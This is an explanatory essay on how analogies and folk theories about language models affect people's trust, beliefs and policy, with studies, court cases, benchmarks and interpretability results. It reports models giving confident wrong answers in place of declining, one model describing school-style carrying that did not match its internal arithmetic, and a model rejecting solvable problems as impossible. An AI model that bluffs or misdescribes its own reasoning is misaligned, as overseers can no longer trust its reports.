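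The idea that chatbots look up their answers has also become partly true, which may make it harder to correct. Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, but the model still composes the answer and may misstate what a web page said. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists this confusion between generating and searching among the errors that studies of users have found.

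Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Copilot, the chatbot built into Microsoft's Edge browser. The students thought aloud as they looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out. They relied partly on their beliefs about internet search. Many thought that rewording a question would change the answer, but that repeating the same question later would give the same answer unless Copilot's sources had changed. But the answer can change even if the sources don't, because software picks each token partly by chance. An evaluator with the same belief might run a test once and treat the result as settled.

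Citations made the students trust Copilot's answers more, but the students did not feel a need to check them. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, they often blamed themselves for writing a poor question. The study had only 20 participants, mostly women and all from one university, so it can't show how common these habits are.

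### What happens when researchers supply the analogy

To find out whether an analogy changes what people believe, researchers have to assign it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, did this with short videos. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how language models learn from data. Only one part differed. It presented language models as machines, and explained how they generate text; as tools, and described the tasks they suit; or as companions with intentions of their own. (The three versions follow Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances.)

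Participants then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The companion video raised the ratings, though not for every kind of capacity:

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
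| Emotional, a group that also includes free will and self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 (no significant difference) |
| Overall human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

These changes are about half a point or less on a seven-point scale. People who saw the companion video still mostly denied that language models have emotions, but a little less firmly. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five of the 40 capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn further conclusions from the comparison, as Gentner's account predicts.

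The machine and tool videos did not noticeably change how much of a mind people attributed to language models. Across all three videos, viewers gave an average rating of 2.51, which was not significantly different from the 2.44 given by people who saw no video. But viewers were more confident in their ratings (4.95 compared with 4.47). So a few minutes of information made people surer of their beliefs, even though different videos led to different beliefs. The experiment can't separate the effect of the analogies on confidence from the effect of the other information in the videos.

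In Cheng and colleagues' survey, people who called AI a friend or an assistant tended to trust it more. In the video study, however, people who saw the companion video trusted the output of language models less (4.31) than people who saw the tool video (4.77), with the other two groups in between. One explanation is that people who already trust AI choose warm metaphors, but hearing a warm metaphor from someone else does not produce trust.

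People who saw the tool or machine video were more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted than people who saw no video (5.39 and 5.15, compared with 4.70). The machine video also made people feel more positive about language models (4.98, compared with 4.48 for no video). None of the videos changed people's confidence that, with training, they could write code to modify a language model.

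In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Participants read responses from a fictitious AI system called Theta to eight difficult factual questions, and chose between two possible answers to each. Half of Theta's responses were wrong. Separately, half contradicted themselves. For example, one response first said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and later said that diving there was completely banned. The researchers counted how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

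The choice of video made no significant difference overall to how often participants agreed with Theta. They agreed 75.8 percent of the time with no video, 75.1 percent after the machine video, 74.4 percent after the tool video and 76.6 percent after the companion video. Whether Theta was right made no significant difference either, and participants agreed with more of its wrong answers (80 percent) than its correct ones (71 percent). Contradictions made a much larger difference. Participants agreed with 85 percent of consistent responses and 62 percent of inconsistent ones.

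People who had seen the machine video reacted more strongly to contradictions. Their agreement fell 30 points, from 87 to 57 percent, compared with 23 points across all participants. In the statistical model, a contradiction cut their odds of agreeing with Theta by a further 44 percent relative to people who had seen no video (p = .004). Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant. But half of the self-contradicting responses gave the right answer, so rejecting them more often would not by itself make people more accurate.

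The companion video again led people to attribute more of a mind to language models, this time on a shorter list of ten capacities. Average ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 in the first study to 5.22, while ratings of emotional capacities hardly changed. Using Theta also seemed to weaken the effect of some videos. Among people who saw the companion video, those who had already answered the factual questions rated cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who had not. In the tool group, the ratings were 4.79 and 5.33. The difference was not significant across all four groups together, so this result is less certain. If it is right, people who work with an unreliable system may stop believing some of what an analogy suggested.

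### Does human-like wording have the same effect?

Most public writing about AI uses words such as "thinks" and "decides" without arguing that a language model is a companion. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether those words matter in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon, into two versions each with the same content. In one version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". In the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

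Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues found evidence that the human-like wording had little or no effect on the answers, using a statistical method that can measure support for no effect.

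A different group read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, and their views did shift, so the survey could detect a change of opinion. Hou and colleagues analysed answers from 815 people in total. They also cite two earlier studies, by Inie and colleagues (2024) and by Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in which anthropomorphic or trust-related language did not change people's overall judgments of AI products.

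These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' findings, because the experiments changed different things and measured different beliefs. The companion video told people what kind of thing a language model is and developed the idea for several minutes, while Hou and colleagues changed scattered words in articles about something else. Someone can come to think that a language model has a little more of a mind without changing their view of who should pay when it causes harm. The effect was small or absent on questions about responsibility and safety testing, which are closer to what overseers decide. Neither study shows how hearing the same comparison every day for years affects people.

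### How analogies reach policy

The participants in these experiments were members of the public. The evidence about officials comes mainly from historical cases and from the reasons officials give for their decisions. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, reviewed much of this evidence in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published by the Institute for Law & AI.

Maas lists 55 analogies that experts, policymakers and the public have used for AI, and sorts them into five groups. They describe what AI is (a brain, an alien, a black box), how it works (an agent, an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (an adviser, a weapon, the new electricity) and what side effects it has (a pollutant). Many of the analogies suggest a response. Governments that see AI as a product can turn to existing product safety law,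 while those that compare it to nuclear weapons may think first of treaties and inspections.

Maas argues that analogies influence a technology long before anyone regulates it, because they affect what engineers build and investors fund. He cites an argument that calling electric cars "computers on wheels" helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines. Soviet researchers concentrated on managing large systems instead of building thinking machines, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the term "AI" until 1987.

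Analogies also affect which experts study a technology and which problems governments notice. Comparing software code to legal text encouraged legal scholars to study software. Campaigners who emphasised the injuries caused by blinding lasers and landmines helped get them banned, but a similar approach worked less well against "killer robots". Maas points out that once governments start to make policy, treating AI as a product can lead them to overlook risks that arise during development, before there is a product.

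These cases show how an analogy could influence policy, but they show less clearly how much it did. Soviet hostility to American science, for example, would have affected research whatever people thought about machines. Maas also describes a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a beast or a virus. Reading about a beast made people more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement, and reading about a virus made them more likely to recommend measures like those used in public health. Most people in both groups still preferred law enforcement.

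In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he now preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and that whoever wins it "wins". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that terms like these distort people's understanding of AI and derail law and policy. Hou and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a change of wording has much immediate effect on opinion. The comparison with a race may matter more than the new name, because slowing down for safety looks like losing when a race has only one winner.

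Maas says that a metaphor cannot be wrong in itself, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This seems right for "the new electricity", which implies few specific facts about AI. But some analogies rest on factual claims. Artists who sued the companies behind the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney called the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that stored compressed copies of the training images. Critics replied that the models store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who measures every picture. If the critics are right, a court that adopts the collage comparison because it believes the copies exist has made an error of fact.

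### The judges and the schoolchildren

In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about a different kind of analogy, one that depended little on how the technology works. Both had to decide whether companies could train language models on books without the authors' permission. US law allows some unauthorised copying as "fair use". Courts consider, among other things, how different the new use is from the original and whether it harms the market for the original.

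In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors argued that AI training would lead to a flood of competing books. Judge William Alsup answered that they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". The decisive point for him was that a child reads books, learns from them and writes different ones. He reasoned that copyright protects authors from people who copy their work, but not from competition by new writers. The authors had not claimed that Anthropic's model, Claude, gave its users copies of their books.

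Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He agreed that training put the books to a very different use. But he wrote that, in its effect on the market, teaching children to write was "not remotely like" creating a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. For Chhabria, the deciding factor was how much competition the copying makes possible. If machine-written books flood the market, people have less reason to write their own, and copyright exists to preserve that incentive.

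In Bartha's terms, Chhabria thought he had found a critical disanalogy. Alsup could accept every fact Chhabria relied on and still disagree, because he did not think the amount of competition mattered to copyright. The judges disagreed about which relation matters legally, which no experiment on a language model could settle.

The analogy also did not determine who won. Both judges ruled that the training before them was fair use. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence that the market for their books would suffer, and he said that such training would be illegal in many circumstances. The comparison to schoolchildren did not address how Anthropic acquired its books. The company had downloaded millions of them from pirate sites to keep in a permanent library. Alsup held that this was not fair use, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle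 the claims.

Chhabria's objection includes a prediction that machine-written books could substantially shrink the market for ordinary romance and spy novels. Sales figures may eventually show whether he was right, but they would not resolve his disagreement with Alsup, who thought copyright law was not concerned with this kind of competition, however much of it there was.

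## Does judging a model as one would judge a person predict what it can do?

People can treat a language model like a person without comparing it to one. They see it do something difficult and assume it can do easier things of the same kind. A manager who learns that a new engineer can solve differential equations does not test the engineer's arithmetic. The manager also expects the engineer to speak up when a question falls outside engineering, because experts usually know roughly where their knowledge ends.

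These expectations work for people because of how people learn. Students learn arithmetic before calculus and keep using it, so people who can do calculus can almost always add. Specialists who bluff tend to get caught, and most learn to be careful. Whether the same expectations work for a model depends on whether its training links those abilities in the same way. That is a separate question from whether people think the model has feelings or intentions.

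### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, used a survey to measure how a person who has seen a language model answer one question estimates its chance of getting another one right. They called this the human generalization function. In an example from MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), someone who sees a model answer questions about inverting matrices might also expect it to be good at simple arithmetic.

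Participants in the survey first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions, and the researchers collected 18,972 judgments in all.

Most randomly chosen pairs changed nobody's mind. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used more of those as the survey went on. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT told them apart 81 percent of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right did so 60 percent of the time, and chance is 50 percent. So people generalize in fairly regular ways, which depend on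 what the questions are about.

BERT's predictions also suggested that people are more likely to change their beliefs after a wrong answer (46 percent) than after a right one (32 percent). A correct answer to an easy question did little to raise expectations for a hard one, but a mistake on an easy question lowered them. A teacher might reason about a pupil in the same way. One participant instead supposed that the model had a database of questions already answered, much as nearly half of Americans did in the 2025 poll.

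Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on whether people are better at judging other people than at judging AI systems. It used high school chemistry questions and short logic puzzles, and participants knew that the answers came from either humans or AI systems, but not which. Their predictions were more often correct about humans, both when they felt confident that the next answer would be right and when they expected a mistake. Prejudice about machines can't explain the difference, since participants didn't know who had answered. The models' right and wrong answers followed a less familiar pattern. But the experiment covered only two kinds of question, and just 15 people supplied the human answers.

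### Why a better model could do worse

If people choose which questions to give a model, its results depend on their choices as well as its ability. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a person who has seen it do the harder calculus may trust it with all three subjects. If so, and if the subjects come up equally often, it will get a third of the questions wrong, while the first model, trusted only with arithmetic, will make no mistakes.

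To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the answers of eight models with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have about them. They scored each pair of questions with a formula:

Score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is how many times as bad it is to trust a wrong answer as to pass up a right one. Someone who puts the chance of a right answer at p can expect p points from using the model and α(1 − p) from not using it, so they should use it only if p is at least α / (1 + α). This threshold is 50 percent when α = 1 and 99 percent when α = 99.

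| Average score (higher is better) | 50% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B), a much smaller model | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models when mistakes did little harm and the worst when they did great harm. Vafa and colleagues concluded that large models can give people false confidence. One likely reason is that a stronger model gets more of the first questions right, so people expect it to do better on related questions, including ones it will fail.

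The evidence for real models is weaker than the thought experiment. At the 99 percent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would trust the answers that turned out wrong, which was a little over 60 percent for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The scores are averages that don't improve when a model makes fewer mistakes, so they do not show that GPT-4 would have done more harm in total. They also rest on 500 sampled pairs and on predicted beliefs, since nobody asked the participants about GPT-4 by name.

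Participants who saw Llama-2 work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a line of arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. The model also kept track of players swapping positions in one football match, then failed on an almost identical question.

### Do newer models generalize more like people?

Those models are now several generations old. Later studies test whether models carry an ability or tendency from one task to another as people do, though they do not repeat the survey. The results vary with the task. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people applied a purely grammatical pattern almost without exception, while language models did consistently worse with passive sentences than with active ones. A person who has grasped such a pattern in one kind of sentence can use it in the other, but a tester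 could not assume this of the models.

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, found that surveys written to measure people's attitudes to risk could predict how risky a model's advice would be in realistic dilemmas. The surveys predicted models' advice better than people's advice. Choices between lotteries, another standard measure of attitudes to risk, predicted neither. So a human test can work for judging a model, but the tester has to find out which tests do.

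The 2024 study's account of how people reason probably still holds, since new models do not change that. Its ranking of models is of little use for judging the models of 2026.

### From a physics score to a factual question

Current models can do things that would mark a person as an outstanding expert. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. Many were variations on calculations in recent papers, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, got 49 right with web access and software tools, at an average cost of under $3, and 46 without web search. Each score comes from a single run.

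An overseer who reads this result might conclude that the model can do easier physics, knows a lot of facts, and will say when it does not know something.

It is roughly right to conclude that a model that does well on research problems in physics will also do well on easier ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on research problems and 90.4 percent on the university-level problems in *Physics* (2025), a benchmark whose results now include 2026 models. Differences in tools and marking could account for the lower university score. Inferring research ability from university-level scores is riskier. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.2 percent on the university problems, almost as well as GPT-6 Astra, but only 54 percent on the research ones.

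The conclusion about facts is right too. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra answered 63 percent of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered 50 percent correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on a revised version of the test.

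The mistake is to expect the model to decline questions it cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model does not decline such questions but gives a wrong answer. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates on the same version of the test of 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra, the model in the physics study, and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

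Suppose an official who has read the physics result asks GPT-6 Astra when an obscure safety rule took effect, and it gives a date. If the question is like those in the test, the model will give a wrong date about half the time when it lacks the right one. The official may overlook this risk by assuming that anything this good at physics would have admitted to being unsure.

The physics study could not have revealed this, because every problem had an answer and wrong answers carried no penalty, so declining could never help. Many tests work the same way. If a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues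 that grading without penalties encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question. A human expert may have taken such exams too, but has also worked with colleagues who remember when the expert bluffed.

Even when a model declines to solve a problem, it may be wrong to do so. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra rejected two of the physics problems as impossible, although both had solutions. An overseer who would believe a physicist who said a problem had no solution should be more cautious about believing the model.

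A model can also be strong in one ability and weaker in another that usually goes with it in people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but 72.6 percent on a set of computer tasks that took it about 40 minutes each. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reading scientific images, the same model answered only 101 of 161 tasks correctly in all three attempts. The leading model did so on 103, so the weakness is common.

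Chandra and colleagues add that choosing a worthwhile problem, or switching to a simpler one when stuck, is a different skill from calculating. In their experience, current agents are poor at choosing and switching problems, though they did not measure this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, had a similar impression that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what the user wanted.

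### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Overtrust means relying on a model where it fails, as the official with the safety rule does. Undertrust means not using a model, or rejecting its answers, where it would have been right. Reasoning about a model as if it were a person can lead to either error.

Someone who hears that a model guesses 59 percent of the time may conclude that most of its answers are false. But the figure leaves out every question the model got right. The September results for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, from the earlier version of the test, make the difference clear:

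| Out of 1,000 difficult questions | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 630 | 500 |
| Wrong | 189 | 75 |
| Declined | 181 | 425 |
| Share of the answers given that were wrong | 23% | 13% |

GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51 percent on this version, but about three quarters of the answers it gave were right. Gemini 4 Argon guessed less often but also gave fewer right answers. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a mistake does, as in Vafa and colleagues' formula. If each wrong answer cancels out α right ones, GPT-6 Astra scores 630 − 189α and Gemini 4 Argon scores 500 − 75α. Gemini 4 Argon scores higher once α exceeds about 1.1, which means a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a right one does good.

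A low guessing rate doesn't prove that a model has expertise either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guessing rate listed for the earlier version in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 1 percent.

Undertrust can also come from assuming that the human expert must be right. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong because the answers differed from the contributors' solutions. When the contributors checked, they found subtle errors in their own work, and the model's answers were correct in every case. Without that check, the evaluation would have underestimated the model.

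### Does experience correct these errors?

Rambachan told MIT that people may get better at judging language models by using them more. His survey could not test this because participants saw one answer at a time and never learned whether their predictions were right. Regular chatbot users in the 2025 poll were no better than other people at saying how chatbots produce answers, though that is different from predicting where chatbots fail.

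People learn from experience only if they find out when they were wrong. A date the model guessed looks just like one it remembered, so a user who doesn't check it learns nothing, or learns to trust the model more. Overseers also start out knowing less about how models go wrong than about how people do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which warns researchers against expecting models to generalize as humans do, notes that researchers have spent years learning why people's answers go wrong and how to detect it. They need new intuitions and measurements for models.

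Experience with AI models also goes out of date. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (February 2025) found that the models of the time failed to solve most research-level problems and were of limited use to researchers. A physicist who tried those models and never revised their opinion would badly underrate GPT-6 Astra.

Guessing rates have fallen with some new models and risen with others. The rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). After Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 50 percent and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 59 percent. Among Google's models, the rate rose from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, which also answered more questions correctly. An overseer used to GPT-5.6 Sol would have been too suspicious of GPT-6 Astra, and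 one used to GPT-6 Astra would be a little too trusting of GPT-6.2 Astra. A colleague's habits rarely change that much overnight, but a model's can whenever its developer replaces it with a new version, often under nearly the same name.

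## Does "autocomplete" predict what language models do?

People who call a language model autocomplete may mean that developers trained it to predict text, which is true, although post-training then adjusts the same weights for other purposes. Or they may mean that it can only predict text, so anything resembling arithmetic, planning or proof must be imitation.

The fact that a model was trained to predict text does not show that this is all it can do, because predicting text well can require other skills. A program that has to predict what follows "245 + 821 =" will do best if it can add. Researchers have to test models to find out whether training produces such skills.

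### Where the parrot and the JPEG came from

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which asked whether the benefits of ever larger language models outweighed their drawbacks, including the energy and money that training uses and collections of text too large for anyone to document. Bender and colleagues also objected that text from the web overrepresents some people. For example, GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a survey had found that 67 percent of American Reddit users were men.

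Bender and colleagues compared language models to parrots in a discussion of how readers respond to machine-written text. They argued that a model receives only sequences of words, without access to their meaning, and produces text by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", and that readers supply the meaning because they are used to text that somebody meant. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Arabic Facebook post, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew. An overseer can take this warning about fluent text seriously without believing that models can only stitch words together.

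But the paper also said that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in the models of its time, and many people turned that into a general account of what models can do. An earlier paper by Bender and Koller made the more specific claim that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals", according to a comment in *hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a LessWrong discussion. GPT-3 could soon do harder sums. The same discussion quotes a co-author of the parrots paper, who later used "parroting" to describe how models learn, which is by being rewarded for correctly predicting the next piece of text. That is a claim about training, and a model trained this way might still be able to add. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still classes language models as machines for generating synthetic media, alongside image and video generators.

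The other famous comparison, from Chiang's (2023) *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, starts with a Xerox machine at a German construction company that changed the numbers on a floor plan. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13. To save space, the machine stored a single image for patches that looked alike, and it had matched the three labels. Chiang, a science fiction writer, thought ChatGPT did something similar with the text of the web. In his account, training compresses the text, most of the exact wording is lost, and the model fills the gaps with something plausible. A made-up fact is then like the wrong room size, because it is legible and readers can detect it only by checking the original.

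That is a useful prediction, and the high guessing rates of some 2026 models suggest that it still holds for obscure facts. But people came to treat "autocomplete", like "parrot", as a complete description. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that such phrases become folk theories when people separate them from their original arguments.

### Failures that the training predicts

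In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked out from how language models are trained where they should make mistakes. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Shifting every letter back decodes any message, so a person who can decode one sentence can normally decode another.

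A text predictor should be less consistent. McCoy and colleagues explained why using Bayes' rule, a formula for combining evidence with prior expectations:

P(answer | code) is proportional to P(code | answer) × P(answer)

P(code | answer) measures how well an answer fits the coded letters, and P(answer) measures how common that answer is in text. Only one answer really fits a cipher. A perfect decoder would give every other answer a fit of zero, and it would not matter how common they were. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exactly zero. Suppose the letters favour the right sentence over a wrong one by ten to one, but the wrong sentence is a hundred times as common. The wrong sentence then comes out ten times as likely. (McCoy and colleagues did not claim that models actually perform this calculation, only that it describes the problem they have to solve.)

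They predicted that models would do better when the right answer was probable text and when the task was a common one. They also expected a smaller benefit when the input was probable text. To test this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make the text more improbable still. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

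| Task | What varied | Accuracy, probable or common | Accuracy, improbable or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |

The choice of cipher also mattered. A shift of 13, which people in online forums use to hide spoilers, is over a hundred times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

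Here the autocomplete comparison led to definite, correct predictions that someone judging GPT-4 as they would a person would not have made. But the predictions were about which questions are harder for a model, and McCoy and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming models could never answer the hard ones.

### Do reasoning models still show the effect?

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to work through problems step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. o1 did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable.

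The gap between common and rare tasks was harder to find. o1 scored 100 percent when it formed acronyms from first letters and 99.9 percent when it used second letters, which is a much rarer task. Scores that high leave almost no room for a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, which an evaluator looking only at accuracy would have missed.

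McCoy and colleagues concluded that predicting a model's behaviour requires considering everything its developers trained it for. o1's training in reasoning could explain why it improved, and its remaining weaknesses could come from the training on text that it probably also received. On this view, the autocomplete comparison becomes less informative as developers put more effort into post-training.

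Later studies found similar patterns in other models. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o was equally accurate on the first, second and third letters of an answer only when the text was ordinary English and the shift was 3, which Julius Caesar is supposed to have used. It may have memorised how English words look in that cipher. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), more detailed instructions improved models' decoding, especially for uncommon shifts. The instructions may have helped by explaining what to do at the end of the alphabet. So at least some of these failures depend on how people word the request.

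The models in these experiments are now old, and an agent that can run code could decode any shift cipher with a few lines. An overseer can check whether the weakness matters in a particular system by giving the system the tools it will have in use and testing it on the same task twice, once with a likely answer and once with an unlikely one.

### A planned rhyme and a misdescribed sum

A model's accuracy does not show how it reaches its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. They built a simplified substitute for the model out of parts called features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a rhyme. They used it to guess how the model worked, then tested the guesses by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

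Lindsey and colleagues tested how a model writes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise until it needed a rhyme. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature at that point changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When they inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70 percent of the time.

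This counts against the simple comparison with a phone keyboard, which doesn't represent words several places ahead. Someone reasoning from that comparison would expect the model not to represent "rabbit" until it reached the end of the line.

The result is consistent with the model having learned to plan through text prediction. A comment in *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, another LessWrong discussion, gives a simpler example. A model that is about to write "astronomer" must first write "an" rather than "a", so training on the next word already rewards looking one word ahead.

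The second test was the sum 36 + 59. One group of features computed an approximate total, near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave the right answer, 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, the method taught in school.

That explanation is what the autocomplete comparison would predict. People who explain a sum in writing usually describe carrying, so a description of carrying is the likely continuation, whatever happened inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a separate process. An official who asks a model why it rejected an application could likewise get the reasons people usually give for rejecting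 one. (People also misdescribe their own thinking, so a wrong explanation does not prove that a system is only predicting text.)

The arithmetic itself fits the autocomplete comparison less well. The feature that combined 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. The model had learned a method of adding from text and could use it where nobody had written a sum.

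Lindsey and colleagues could satisfactorily explain how the model worked on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned words in about half the poems. Their examples show that a model trained to predict text can plan a rhyme, but not how often models plan.

### Can a text predictor discover something new?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) that the parrot and JPEG metaphors are true in a sense, but argued that they miss what matters about models. He compared two versions of GPT-3. The smaller gave the correct next token a probability of roughly 14 percent and the larger roughly 17.7 percent, so the larger was only a slightly better "parrot". But on three-digit subtraction, the smaller got 9.2 percent of answers right and the larger 94.2 percent. Part of that gap arises because a single wrong digit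 makes the whole answer wrong. Even so, an overseer who knew only how well each version predicted text could not have known which one could subtract.

Saving a JPEG repeatedly makes it blurrier, so Chiang expected developers to keep model-written text out of the training data for new models. He wrote that his comparison with lossy compression would no longer hold if models began producing text good enough to train on.

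Post-training on problems with checkable answers now partly meets that condition, because the model learns from its own attempts after a program marks them. Barak pointed to a precedent in AlphaGo, a program that first learned to predict human moves in the board game Go and then surpassed human players by playing against itself. A photocopier cannot improve in this way because it gets no feedback on the quality of its copies.

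In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open problem in computer science. The proof implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

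The model cannot have copied the proof, since nobody had written one. It could have combined ideas from earlier mathematics, but human mathematicians also build on earlier definitions and theorems. If the claim that models only recombine is broad enough to cover such work, it no longer predicts that a model will fail at any particular problem. Anyone who took the claim to mean that models could not solve famous open problems was wrong.

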